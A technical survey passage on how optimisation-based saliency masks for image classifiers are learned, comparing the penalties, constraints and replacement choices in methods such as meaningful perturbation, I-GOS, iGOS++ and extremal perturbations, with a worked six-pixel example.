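# Priors and constraints in optimisation-based saliency methods for neural networks

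## How a saliency mask is learned and what the designer must choose

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number showing how much it mattered to a neural network's answer about the image. Optimisation-based saliency methods find this map by hiding parts of the image, running the network on the altered image, and adjusting what is hidden until they find a small region that is enough to keep the network's answer, or whose removal is enough to spoil it. Researchers have published such methods since 2017, mostly for networks that classify photographs. The designer of each method had to decide beforehand what an acceptable region looks like.

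An image classifier takes an image and returns one number per class. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained on 1.3 million photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns probabilities for 1,000 classes. Its last step, the softmax, converts each class's unbounded score into a probability by dividing the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. People use "class score" for both the unbounded score and the probability. The choice between them matters when maximising the number, because a probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score before the softmax when they generated images to maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

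Simonyan and colleagues also made one of the earliest saliency maps for deep networks. They started with a linear classifier, which computes its score by multiplying each pixel's value by a fixed weight, summing the results and adding a constant. They treated pixels with large weights as important. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they used the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that this reasoning fails even for the linear classifier, because its gradient equals its weights and every image would get the same map. They argued that deleting a pixel is a better test, because setting it to zero removes its weight times its value from the score, and that amount depends on the image.

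The simplest deletion test slides a patch over the picture. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". Even in this test, the designer must choose the size of the patch. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based alternative, compares six sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and recommends 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance.

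Covering one patch at a time also misses joint effects. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and the network returns a high score for "seal" if either is visible. Covering either one alone barely changes the score, so the occlusion map is nearly flat, even though covering both would sharply lower the score. Detecting such cases requires testing combinations of regions.

Testing every possible mask is infeasible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and the number of ways to keep some and hide the rest has more than 15,000 digits. The problem is also hard in general for exact methods that avoid testing every mask. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) called a set of inputs relevant if fixing it keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability while the other inputs vary at random. They showed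 that deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that computer scientists assume to be significantly harder than NP. Approximating the smallest relevant set is also hard. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. These are worst-case results for logic circuits that neural networks of moderate size can represent. They don't establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network and photograph, but they explain why methods in this literature use heuristics.

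### The objective

The usual heuristic is to learn a mask: an array of numbers from 0 to 1, one per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 hides it. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, give the general form of the search. It looks for the mask that maximises

class score of the masked image − λ × area of the mask − β × roughness of the mask

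where λ and β are weights that the designer sets. They work as exchange rates. λ fixes how much class score the search will give up to hide one more pixel, and β how much it will give up for a tidier outline.

The preservation search looks for a small region that keeps the score high when the mask hides everything else. The deletion search looks for a small region whose removal makes the score fall, so it penalises hidden pixels instead of kept ones. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and use a picture of seals to show how much they can differ. The sufficient region contains part of one seal's face, and the classifier is over 90% confident from that region alone. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal in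 the picture. Their objective scores a single mask on both criteria.

Hiding a pixel means replacing it with something else, which the designer must choose. In the common formula, the network receives m × x + (1 − m) × r at each pixel, where m is the mask value, x the original pixel and r the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) pasted the kept pixels onto a random training image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) blended a heavily blurred copy with a strongly distorted one. No option is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal remark that a region painted plain green may count as grass, and so raise the score of any class that often appears with grass.

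The area term is usually the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask values when they lie between 0 and 1. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) warns that without such terms, a mask-producing network may learn to keep the whole image when it is trained to preserve the prediction, or to hide the whole image when it is trained to destroy it. Some designers use the average mask value instead of the sum. The sum is larger by a factor equal to the number of pixels, which is 50,176 for a typical 224 × 224 image, so area weights from different papers can't be compared directly unless both use the same convention.

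The usual measure of roughness is total variation (TV), the summed difference between neighbouring mask values. Scattered dots have higher TV than a compact blob. Dabkowski and Gal square the differences before adding them, which penalises soft edges less than sharp ones. A drop from 1 to 0 in one step adds 1 to the penalty either way, but the same drop in four equal steps adds 1 with plain differences and only 0.25 with squares. The roughness term is meant to suppress artifacts, which are mask patterns that change the score through their own shape or contrast rather than through what they show or hide.

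Designers also get smoothness by learning a small mask and enlarging it. Fong and Vedaldi combined this with a TV term, learning a mask of 28 by 28 values and upsampling it by a factor of 8. The optimisation then adjusts 784 values instead of 50,176, and the enlarged mask cannot contain patterns much finer than 8 pixels across.

The area and TV terms are penalties. They discourage unwanted masks, but such a mask can still be the optimum if it raises the class score enough. The low resolution is a constraint, which every mask must satisfy. Some later methods replace the area penalty with a constraint that fixes the mask's area. Penalties and constraints both express priors, which are assumptions about what a mask should look like that come from the designer rather than the model.

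Once the designer has made these choices, a program searches for the mask by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. Here it adjusts the mask and keeps the network's weights fixed. A mask of only zeros and ones has no gradient, so designers allow every value in between. The program starts from an initial mask, builds the masked image, runs the network, and computes how the objective would respond to a small change in each mask value. It then moves all the values slightly in the improving direction and repeats, for 300 rounds in Fong and Vedaldi's method and 2,000 in Trędowicz and colleagues'. The search stops at a mask that small changes do not improve, which may not be the best one. Dabkowski and Gal avoid a separate search for each image by training a second network, on the same objective, to output a mask in a single pass.

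A designer may set two thresholds. The first is a minimum class score, and the method looks for the smallest mask that reaches it. Fong and colleagues allow this minimum to be any fraction of the score on the original image, and use the full score in their experiments. The second threshold turns a mask of intermediate values into a region with an edge. Dabkowski and Gal use a threshold of 0.5 when they draw boxes around objects.

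Learned masks are attractive because anyone can check the result. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes checking a mask by seeing what and how much it deletes, then reading the class probability on what remains. A gradient map can't be checked as directly. But the check confirms only that this mask, with this replacement for the deleted content, gives this score. It doesn't explain why the search returned this mask rather than another.

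### Six pixels

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how much the choices can matter. Suppose an image has six pixels in a row, which contribute 3, −1, 2, 0.5, −2 and 1 to a linear class score, so the whole image scores 3.5. A hidden pixel contributes nothing, and each kept pixel incurs a penalty of 0.25.

With no penalty on roughness, the search can consider each pixel separately and keep it if it contributes more than 0.25. The best mask keeps pixels 1, 3, 4 and 6. The masked image scores 6.5, well above the original, because the mask hides every pixel that lowers the class score. Subtracting 1 for the four kept pixels leaves a total of 5.5.

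We now add a penalty of 1 for each pair of neighbouring pixels where one is kept and the other is hidden. The old mask has four such pairs, so its total drops to 1.5. The best mask now keeps pixels 1 to 4. Its score is 3 − 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, and subtracting 1 for area and 1 for its one such pair leaves a total of 2.5. The next-best mask keeps pixels 1 to 4 and 6, and totals 2.25. The model is the same, but the map now includes pixel 2, which counts against the class, and omits pixel 6, which counts for it.

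The cost of 1 was arbitrary, and other values give other maps:

| Cost of each change | Pixels kept by the best mask | Score of the masked image |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.625 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4.5 |
| above 1.5 | all six | 3.5 |

In the last row, the penalty far outweighs the score. The mask keeps the whole image because this avoids every edge, so the map no longer distinguishes one pixel from another.

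The other choices also change the map, even without the roughness penalty. If the grey that replaces hidden pixels contributes 0.5 at every position, keeping pixel 4 gains nothing, so the best mask drops it. If the designer instead asks for the smallest mask that reaches the original score of 3.5, there are three equally small masks, each made up of pixel 1 and one of pixels 3, 4 and 6. If the designer accepts 80% of the original score, pixel 1 alone is enough.

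The cut-off on mask values matters when the search stops early. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and moves by a tenth of its gradient each round, staying between 0 and 1. After five rounds, pixels 1 and 3 are at 1, pixel 6 is at 0.875, pixel 4 is at 0.625, and pixels 2 and 5 are at 0. A cut-off of 0.5 marks all four helpful pixels as salient, but a cut-off of 0.7 leaves out pixel 4.

This toy case doesn't need a mask because the six contributions can be read directly. A deep network has no such list, so the person looking at a map has no right answer to compare it with and cannot tell which parts came from the penalty. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) criticises the whole approach on these grounds, because heuristics, constraints, priors and thresholds allow outside influence on the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the neighbouring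 methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, and concludes that none is free of assumptions and that authors should state the ones they make. This suggests that switching to those methods would not avoid the problem. Assumptions are easy enough to state, but there is still a dispute over what anyone can learn about the model from a map that depends on them.

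## The case for building priors into the mask

Fong and Vedaldi defend these assumptions by first defining an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. For a network that detects robins, one rule is that it answers yes exactly when the picture shows a robin. Another is that rotating the picture doesn't change the answer. Each rule will sometimes be wrong, and its error rate measures how faithful it is to the model.

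An error rate is an average over a set of cases. For the robin rule, the cases come from a distribution of pictures, and for the rotation rule, they come from a range of angles. Knowing that the answer stays the same under any rotation up to 30 degrees is more informative than knowing it for 5 degrees, but we still don't know what happens when someone covers the bird's head. Asking for an explanation therefore includes choosing which family of changes to consider.

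If this is right, every saliency method involves choosing a family of image changes. A gradient map predicts the network's response to tiny changes of any pixel in any direction, and Fong and Vedaldi think the breadth of this family helps explain why gradient maps highlight parts of the picture that look irrelevant. Dropping the priors from a mask search isn't neutral either, because it widens the family to every pattern that an array of numbers can express.

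*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* argues for masks that produce images representative of the network's "normal operating conditions". A network trained on natural photographs can behave erratically on images it would almost never receive in use, and a search that only tries to lower the class score tends to find such images. In one of the paper's examples, the mask for a photograph of a cup consists of fine swirls along the rim. In another, the mask adds sharp marks to the sky and leaves the pole in the picture alone. The paper accepts that these artifacts are informative about part of the network's behaviour, but it aims to explain how the network behaves under normal conditions.

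Both examples come from searches that used priors, although this is easy to miss. The captions list area and TV penalties for each, and the weights for the sky mask equal those in the finished method. The sky mask replaced hidden pixels with a constant colour, whereas the finished method uses blur. So penalties of that size did not prevent artifacts by themselves, and the other parts of the method must matter too.

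The argument shows that somebody has to choose a family of changes, but not that smooth patches of blur are the right one. A photograph with a blurred oval in the middle is an unusual input. Fong and Vedaldi partly concede this. They have no access to the process that generates images, so they call blur, noise and constant colour "proxies" for plausible changes.

### Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective

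The finished method looks for the mask m that minimises

λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|change in m between neighbours|³ + average class score of the masked image over small random shifts

with λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. The classifier is GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and the class score is its softmax probability. Because a probability can fall by at most 1, we can compare all three terms on one scale.

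With a mask of 28 by 28 cells, hiding the entire image adds only about 0.08 to the L1 term. This penalty is lenient, since hiding one more cell is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

The TV term penalises sharp edges heavily. Cubing the differences favours gradual edges even more than squaring does. Before weighting, a drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 if it happens in a single step, but only 0.06 if it happens in four equal steps. After weighting, a sharp-edged block of 10 by 10 hidden cells adds 0.01 to the penalty for its area and 0.4 for the 40 pairs of neighbours along its outline. An isolated hidden cell adds 0.04 for its outline. With area included, 25 such cells add slightly more than 1, the largest possible drop in probability, so the penalty effectively rules out such a mask at these settings.

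An exponent of 3 does little against low-contrast artifacts. A chequerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.9 across the whole mask incurs a penalty of only about 0.02, because the cube of 0.1 is 0.001. With plain differences, the penalty would be about 1.5. The method therefore relies on its other parts to stop these artifacts.

One of these is smoothing. After enlarging the low-resolution mask, the program applies a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide, which would flatten the chequerboard almost completely. Another is jitter, in which the program shifts the image by 0 to 3 pixels relative to the mask in each round and averages over the shifts. A patch that covers a dog's face still covers it after a 3-pixel shift, but a pattern that works only when aligned with particular pixels loses its effect.

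The replacement is a Gaussian blur of up to 10 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi chose it because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily. The mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing the original with a blurred copy. (Their printed formula has this backwards: a value of 1 gives the most blur, although for the other two replacements it leaves the pixel intact.)

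*Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"* applies settings tuned for GoogLeNet, nearly unchanged, to two other convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. The masks for all three networks generally cover the same or similar parts of the image, but the GoogLeNet masks look slightly better, probably because of the tuning. The supplement also explains the preference for deletion over preservation. A photograph always contains some evidence for the class that a mask can delete, but if the score is already low, a mask that tries to raise it may only be able to do so by introducing artifacts.

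### How the masks did in tests

To find out whether the masks depended on their fine detail, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them. They blurred each mask further, cut it into a plain shape at thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and used the shapes to edit 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly as the threshold rose, whether they filled the shape with blur, noise or a constant colour. Because they had used only blur to learn the masks, this is good evidence that the masks' effect did not depend on blurring or on delicate patterns. It is weaker evidence that the masks marked the right regions, because a higher threshold hides more of the picture and this test did not compare the learned shapes with other shapes of equal size.

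They also tested whether the regions were small. For each saliency method, they drew the tightest box around the highlighted area at several thresholds, blurred the inside of the box, and recorded how far the probability fell. On average, the boxes needed to remove 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score were smallest for their masks. This test favours their method, though, because the competing maps came from procedures that don't look for compact regions, and the test used the same blur as the mask search.

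In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, although most people would expect the jar of sauce to matter more. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring the jar. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the pictures they looked at. This is one example and an informal count, but it answers the worry that the mask reflects the priors rather than the network. The penalties favour compact blobs, and a jar is at least as compact as a spoon, so the preference for the spoon must have come from the network.

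The same kind of check on an image of a truck compared the learned mask with another method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, which highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen using the learned mask sharply lowered it.

A larger study of animals is harder to interpret. Across 3,558 photographs, the masks hid eyes more strongly than feet on average in each of the 76 classes. This may well be because GoogLeNet relies on faces, but the TV penalty would also favour hiding the head, since that requires a single outline and hiding four feet requires several.

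The priors also caused failures. In a test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method did not produce useful maps for very small objects. They blame the L1 and TV penalties, which give well-formed masks for easily visible objects. The arithmetic above suggests one way this could happen. If the class starts with a probability of 0.03, deleting the object can lower that probability by at most 0.03, but a sharp hole of one cell already adds 0.04 to the penalties. Size alone does not explain the failures, since Fong and Vedaldi also found that the method did surprisingly well on some very small traffic lights.

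### Training a network to draw the mask

Dabkowski and Gal, working on the same problem at the same time, found a subtler artifact. They searched for a mask, without requiring it to be smooth, for a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a tabby cat. The resulting mask changed the pixels so slightly that a person can barely tell, yet the classifier no longer recognised the cat. Such a mask does not show where the evidence for "tabby cat" lies.

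Their objective, which scores one mask on both preservation and deletion, minimises

λ₁ × TV + λ₂ × average mask value − log(class score of the kept region) + λ₃ × (class score after removing that region)^λ₄

The logarithm heavily penalises losing the class. The penalty is 0.1 when the class probability on the kept region is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The exponent λ₄, set to 0.3, maintains a strong incentive to remove the last traces of evidence. With λ₃ = 5, lowering the probability after removal from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the objective by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

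The published weights for the TV and area terms, 10 and 0.001, don't fit this formula. Keeping the whole image would incur an area penalty of 0.001 and no TV penalty. Even a mask that fades evenly from 1 on one side to 0 on the other would incur a TV penalty of about 10, so for a confidently classified photograph the best mask would keep the whole image. The published masks follow individual objects closely, which suggests that the two weights were swapped or that the code scales the terms differently. Anyone who wants to reproduce the prior should check this first.

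Dabkowski and Gal argue that searching for a mask separately for each image leads to overfitting. The mask can fit peculiarities of one photograph, and a TV penalty large enough to prevent this makes the mask blurry. They therefore use a masking network to avoid overfitting as well as to gain speed. They trained a separate network for each classifier, using 250,000 ImageNet photographs. The network takes the image and the requested class as inputs. Its first part is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed.

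They describe this masking network as "some sort of a 'regulariser'", because its structure makes some patterns easier to produce than others. It could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks, but it would have to do so for many images with a single set of weights. They made this harder still by drawing a new replacement for the removed pixels each time, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

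The drawback is that this prior is much harder to inspect than a TV term, because we can calculate how much a TV term penalises an edge but can't list the patterns that a trained network produces easily. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their masking network may have biases of its own and leave these for later study. They also trained a version from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images, and got readable masks, so a pre-trained encoder isn't necessary, at least on small images. This result doesn't show how much the ResNet-50 shaped the ImageNet masks.

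Training also had to make the mask depend on the requested class. When the training labels were always correct, the network masked the dominant object in every picture, regardless of the requested class. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false label 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area penalty, so the network could reduce its loss only by returning an empty mask.

This solved the problem, but it affects what an empty map means. For a false label, training never uses the classifier. If the classifier wrongly gave a high probability to "street sign" in a picture without one, the masking network would still have learned to return an empty map. An empty map may therefore reflect the dataset's labels rather than the classifier's behaviour.

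On GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around these masks missed the annotated object in 36.9% of ImageNet validation images. The error was 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. A low error shows that the masks match the locations of objects, but a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects might produce such masks with little information from the classifier under study.

Their other measure depends more directly on the classifier. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted region, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. The score is log(area) − log(probability), where area is the crop's fraction of the image, with a minimum of 0.05. Lower is better. Because the crop contains no mask, mask artifacts can't improve the score. The learned masks scored 0.318, compared with 0.415 for excitation backpropagation and 0.284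 for boxes drawn by people.

### Keeping the priors and changing the search

A poor map can result from a search that stopped at a local optimum, a mask that is better only than its close neighbours, even when the priors are right. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) kept the L1 and TV penalties but changed how the program updates the mask. The designer already knows that a mask hiding everything brings the class score close to its minimum.

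In each round, Qi and colleagues' method, I-GOS, scales the current mask towards zero in about 20 even steps, computes the gradient of the class score at each, and averages the results. This average, the integrated gradient, tends to point more directly towards low scores. I-GOS then adds the ordinary gradients of the penalties, which keep the mask small and smooth, and looks for a suitable step size. Nobody has proved that this procedure converges, and Qi and colleagues report that it sometimes stops at a local optimum. On ResNet50, it needed 13 rounds on average and took about 6 seconds per image, while the earlier method took 14 to 17 seconds.

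The I-GOS maps were evaluated with two scores. The deletion score is the average class probability as the photograph's pixels are replaced with blurred ones, starting with those the map ranks highest. The insertion score is the average class probability as the original pixels are restored to a blurred copy in the same order. A good map therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. I-GOS optimises only for deletion, so insertion is a partly independent check.

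The most useful experiment for the dispute about priors removes parts of the method. Qi and colleagues ran it on VGG19, a convolutional network from the same period as GoogLeNet:

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without TV | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
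| Without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without TV, the masks become slightly better at lowering the class score and much worse at picking out pixels that support it. The damage is greater at high resolution, where there is more room for artifacts. This is the best evidence in these early papers that a smoothness prior improves a map on a measure the search did not optimise. However, the insertion score itself favours compact masks, because restoring a compact patch brings back more recognisable content than restoring scattered pixels. Qi and colleagues similarly warn against comparing insertion scores across resolutions.

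The "added noise" in the table is random noise that the program mixes into the image at each step of the average. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the map made with noise covers the whole of each leg. Without noise, the mask seems to spoil the classification just by breaking each leg at one point, which leaves most of the evidence unmarked.

The effect of a prior also depends on the optimiser, even when the objective and the network are the same. When Qi and colleagues raised both penalty weights a hundredfold for 28 by 28 masks, the insertion score of I-GOS improved from 0.542 to 0.570, but that of the earlier method fell from 0.534 to 0.521.

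*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later paper from the same research group, describes a search for small regions that uses neither gradient descent nor TV. The search covered combinations of cells in a 7 by 7 grid on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In about 80% of them, a region covering at most a fifth of the picture kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. This supports the assumption that a small region is often enough, though the coarse grid is also a prior. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region with almost no overlap, and a method that returns a single mask will show only one of them.

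### Smoothness that follows the image

By then the group had also concluded that I-GOS often found masks that break important features without covering them, especially at high resolution. In *iGOS++* (2020), Khorram, Lawson and Li therefore learned a deletion mask and a preservation mask together. The product of the two masks has to work for both deletion and preservation, and the penalties apply to that product. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the insertion score rose from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because iGOS++ directly optimises preservation, so insertion is no longer an independent check.

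Khorram and colleagues also changed the smoothness penalty to discourage mask changes where the image is uniform, and so to prevent scattered masks at high resolution. Ordinary TV penalises a change in the mask equally wherever it occurs. Bilateral TV multiplies the penalty at each point by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the change in the image at that point and σ is a setting. Where the image is uniform, d is near 0 and almost the full penalty applies. Where the image changes by 2σ, the penalty falls to about 2% of its full value.

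The map doesn't simply copy edges from the photograph, because the formula can't produce a mask without the network's response. If hiding pixels has no effect on the class score, the area penalty favours a blank mask, however many edges the picture contains. But once the network's response leads to a mask somewhere, the penalty influences where the mask ends.

In the six-pixel example from the previous section, each change in the mask carried a penalty of 1, and the best mask kept pixels 1 to 4. Suppose the picture has a strong edge between pixels 3 and 4, which reduces the penalty for a change there to 0.02. The best mask now keeps pixels 1 to 3 and drops pixel 4, although that pixel supports the class. If the edge lies between pixels 2 and 3 instead, the best mask for the same classifier keeps pixels 1, 3 and 4. This improves the map, because the dropped pixel 2 counts against the class.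 Bilateral TV helps when the boundary of the evidence coincides with an edge in the picture, and misleads otherwise.

In other fields there is good reason to expect the edges of a map to coincide with edges in the image. *The Fast Bilateral Solver* (2015) uses the same idea to clean up depth maps, where distance usually jumps at the outline of an object. *Uncertainty Inspired RGB-D Saliency Detection* (2020) applies a similar penalty to a different task, also called saliency, in which the goal is to outline the most prominent object in a scene. A correct map for that task follows the object's edges by definition. A classifier, however, may rely on half a face or on texture with no clear boundary, so a map of what it relies on need not follow the edges in the image.

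Outlines also make a map look convincing. Qi and colleagues warned that two older methods, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, partly reconstruct the image and highlight object boundaries that need not reflect what the model has learned. A mask that ends neatly at the edge of a bird is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the whole bird. A direct test would be to run iGOS++ with ordinary and bilateral TV on the same network, then check whether the pixels that differ between the two maps affect the class score.

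The group's best practical result does not depend on the outline. They applied iGOS++ to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some maps highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image. Characters have strong edges, so bilateral TV imposes only a small penalty for marking them. But Khorram and colleagues then gave the network heavily blurred X-rays of pneumonia patients, which it classified as normal. When they restored only the text, the prediction changed to COVID-19. Removing such characters from the training images substantially improved the classifier's performance on new images.

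## The case for fixed constraints instead of weighted penalties

Raising the penalty weights a hundredfold improved the I-GOS maps and worsened those of the method before it, but neither result shows which weight is right. Fong and colleagues argued in 2019 that this question has no good answer, because class score, mask area and roughness have no common unit and a weighted sum of them therefore has no clear meaning. Two settings of the weights give two masks, each optimal for its own setting, and there is no clear way to compare them.

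Fong and colleagues proposed instead fixing the fraction of the image that the mask keeps, say 10%, and searching only among sufficiently smooth masks of that area. Because area and smoothness are constrained in advance, the search maximises only the class score. They call the result an extremal perturbation. The designer repeats the search for several areas and reports a\*, the smallest area at which the score reaches a required level.

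The six pixels in the example contribute 3, −1, 2, 0.5, −2 and 1. The table gives the best mask of each size, first with no restriction on shape and then with a simple smoothness constraint that allows only unbroken runs of pixels.

| Number of pixels kept | Best mask of any shape | Score | Best unbroken run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 5 | 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
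| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 6.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | all | 3.5 | all | 3.5 |

With no restriction on shape, two pixels are still enough to match the whole image's score of 3.5, and one is enough for 80% of it. But the earlier search left three two-pixel masks tied, and maximising the score at each size selects the one with pixels 1 and 3.

The runs show another advantage of fixing the area. With a penalty of λ for each kept pixel, the best run is pixels 1 to 4 if λ is below 0.5, and pixel 1 alone if λ is between 0.5 and 3. The three-pixel run is at best tied with the other two, when λ is exactly 0.5. Adjusting λ therefore makes the mask jump from four pixels to one, whereas fixing the area at three finds the missing mask directly. Such jumps can happen whenever the gain from extra area does not shrink steadily, for example when two parts of an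 object raise the score only together.

### How the search keeps to an area

Fixing the sum of the mask values does not produce a clear region. *Discretely-constrained deep network for weakly supervised segmentation* (2019), a paper on outlining objects, points out that a value of 0.5 at every pixel gives the same sum as 1 at half the pixels and 0 at the rest. Counting the values close to 1 would avoid this, but would require choosing a cutoff.

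Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list of zeros followed by ones. The number of ones is the number of pixels the mask may keep, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. For two pixels out of six, the target is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask that fully keeps any two pixels and hides the rest has a penalty of zero. A mask with 1/3 everywhere also sums to 2, but its penalty is 1.33. The penalty controls the area and pushes the values towards 0 and 1, without favouring any position in the image.

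This loss also needs a weight. Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computer's arithmetic allows, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the search, because they expect a large enough weight to have little effect on which mask is chosen. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, prove a supporting result for an averaged version of the loss, taken from a method for explaining video classifiers. They show that, under assumptions about the prediction loss, the gap between requested and actual area shrinks at least in proportion to 1/λ. In practice the match is still imperfect, and Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, found that the actual area followed the requested one more consistently in their variant than in the original method.

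### How the masks stay smooth

The program learns a small auxiliary mask and spreads each of its values over the surrounding pixels with a kernel that is flat in the middle and fades towards the edge. (The printed formula for the kernel is missing the minus sign that would make it fade.) With ordinary smoothing, which takes a weighted average, small regions would never reach full strength. For example, if the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a single 1 among zeros is reduced to 0.5.

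Max-convolution instead multiplies each nearby value by the corresponding kernel value and takes the largest product. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the single 1 stays at 1 and its neighbours become 0.5. Fong and colleagues prove that a pixel at 1 in the auxiliary mask stays at 1 and that the final mask never changes more steeply than the kernel, a limit that is a constraint rather than a penalty like TV.

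A maximum is hard to optimise by gradient descent because only the largest product receives a gradient. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, an average that weights each value v by exp(v/T), with 1/T set to about 20. For the values 1 and 0.9, this gives 0.988, and the smaller value has 12% of the weight, so the search can still adjust it. The result approaches the true maximum as T approaches zero and the plain mean as T grows.

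As in Fong and Vedaldi's method, the mask value sets the strength of the blur at each pixel. To avoid computing a new blur for every pixel in every round, the program prepares a blur pyramid, a series of increasingly blurred copies of the photograph, and interpolates between neighbouring copies.

In the main experiments, Fong and colleagues applied the method to VGG16, using the score before the softmax. They searched separately for masks covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. Each search began with the whole image visible and ran for 1,600 iterations.

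The area constraint also works without any smoothness prior. Fong and colleagues applied it to a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, each of which records where the layer responds to one learned pattern. Channels have no neighbours, so the mask needs no smoothing kernel, and "area" means the number of channels kept. In one example, keeping 25 channels was enough to reach the original class score.

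### How the score changes with area

Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence could only lower the score, so the best mask of a larger area should never score less than the best mask of a smaller one. This held for all areas below a\* in 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that the network usually integrates evidence monotonically. The result also suggests that the search did not often end in poor local optima, since each mask comes from a separate run and such failures would often have put the scores out of order.

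Restricting the test to areas below a\* makes it easier to pass. Every mask tested scores below the required score, which is that of the original image. If the test used the six areas of the main experiments, an image with a\* at 5% or 10% would have at most one smaller area, so there would be nothing to compare and the image would pass automatically. The percentage of images that pass therefore depends partly on how many need only a small region.

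Beyond a\*, the expectation can fail. In a photograph of a porcupine, the preserved region scored higher than the entire image once it covered about 15% of the area. The score must then fall at some point as the mask grows to include everything. In the toy example, the score also peaks at 6.5 with four pixels and falls to 3.5 with all six, because the last two pixels count against the class. In a real network, the blur or the outline of the mask may also raise the score, and a single curve isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

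When deletion was tested on the same photograph, blurring the best region of about 20% lowered the score to roughly what it was with the whole image blurred, so the rest of the image did little to support the class by itself. The preservation result also makes the required score harder to justify. If a region can exceed the original score, that score is just one possible cut-off, even though matching it sounds like preserving everything the network used.

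### What the designer still sets

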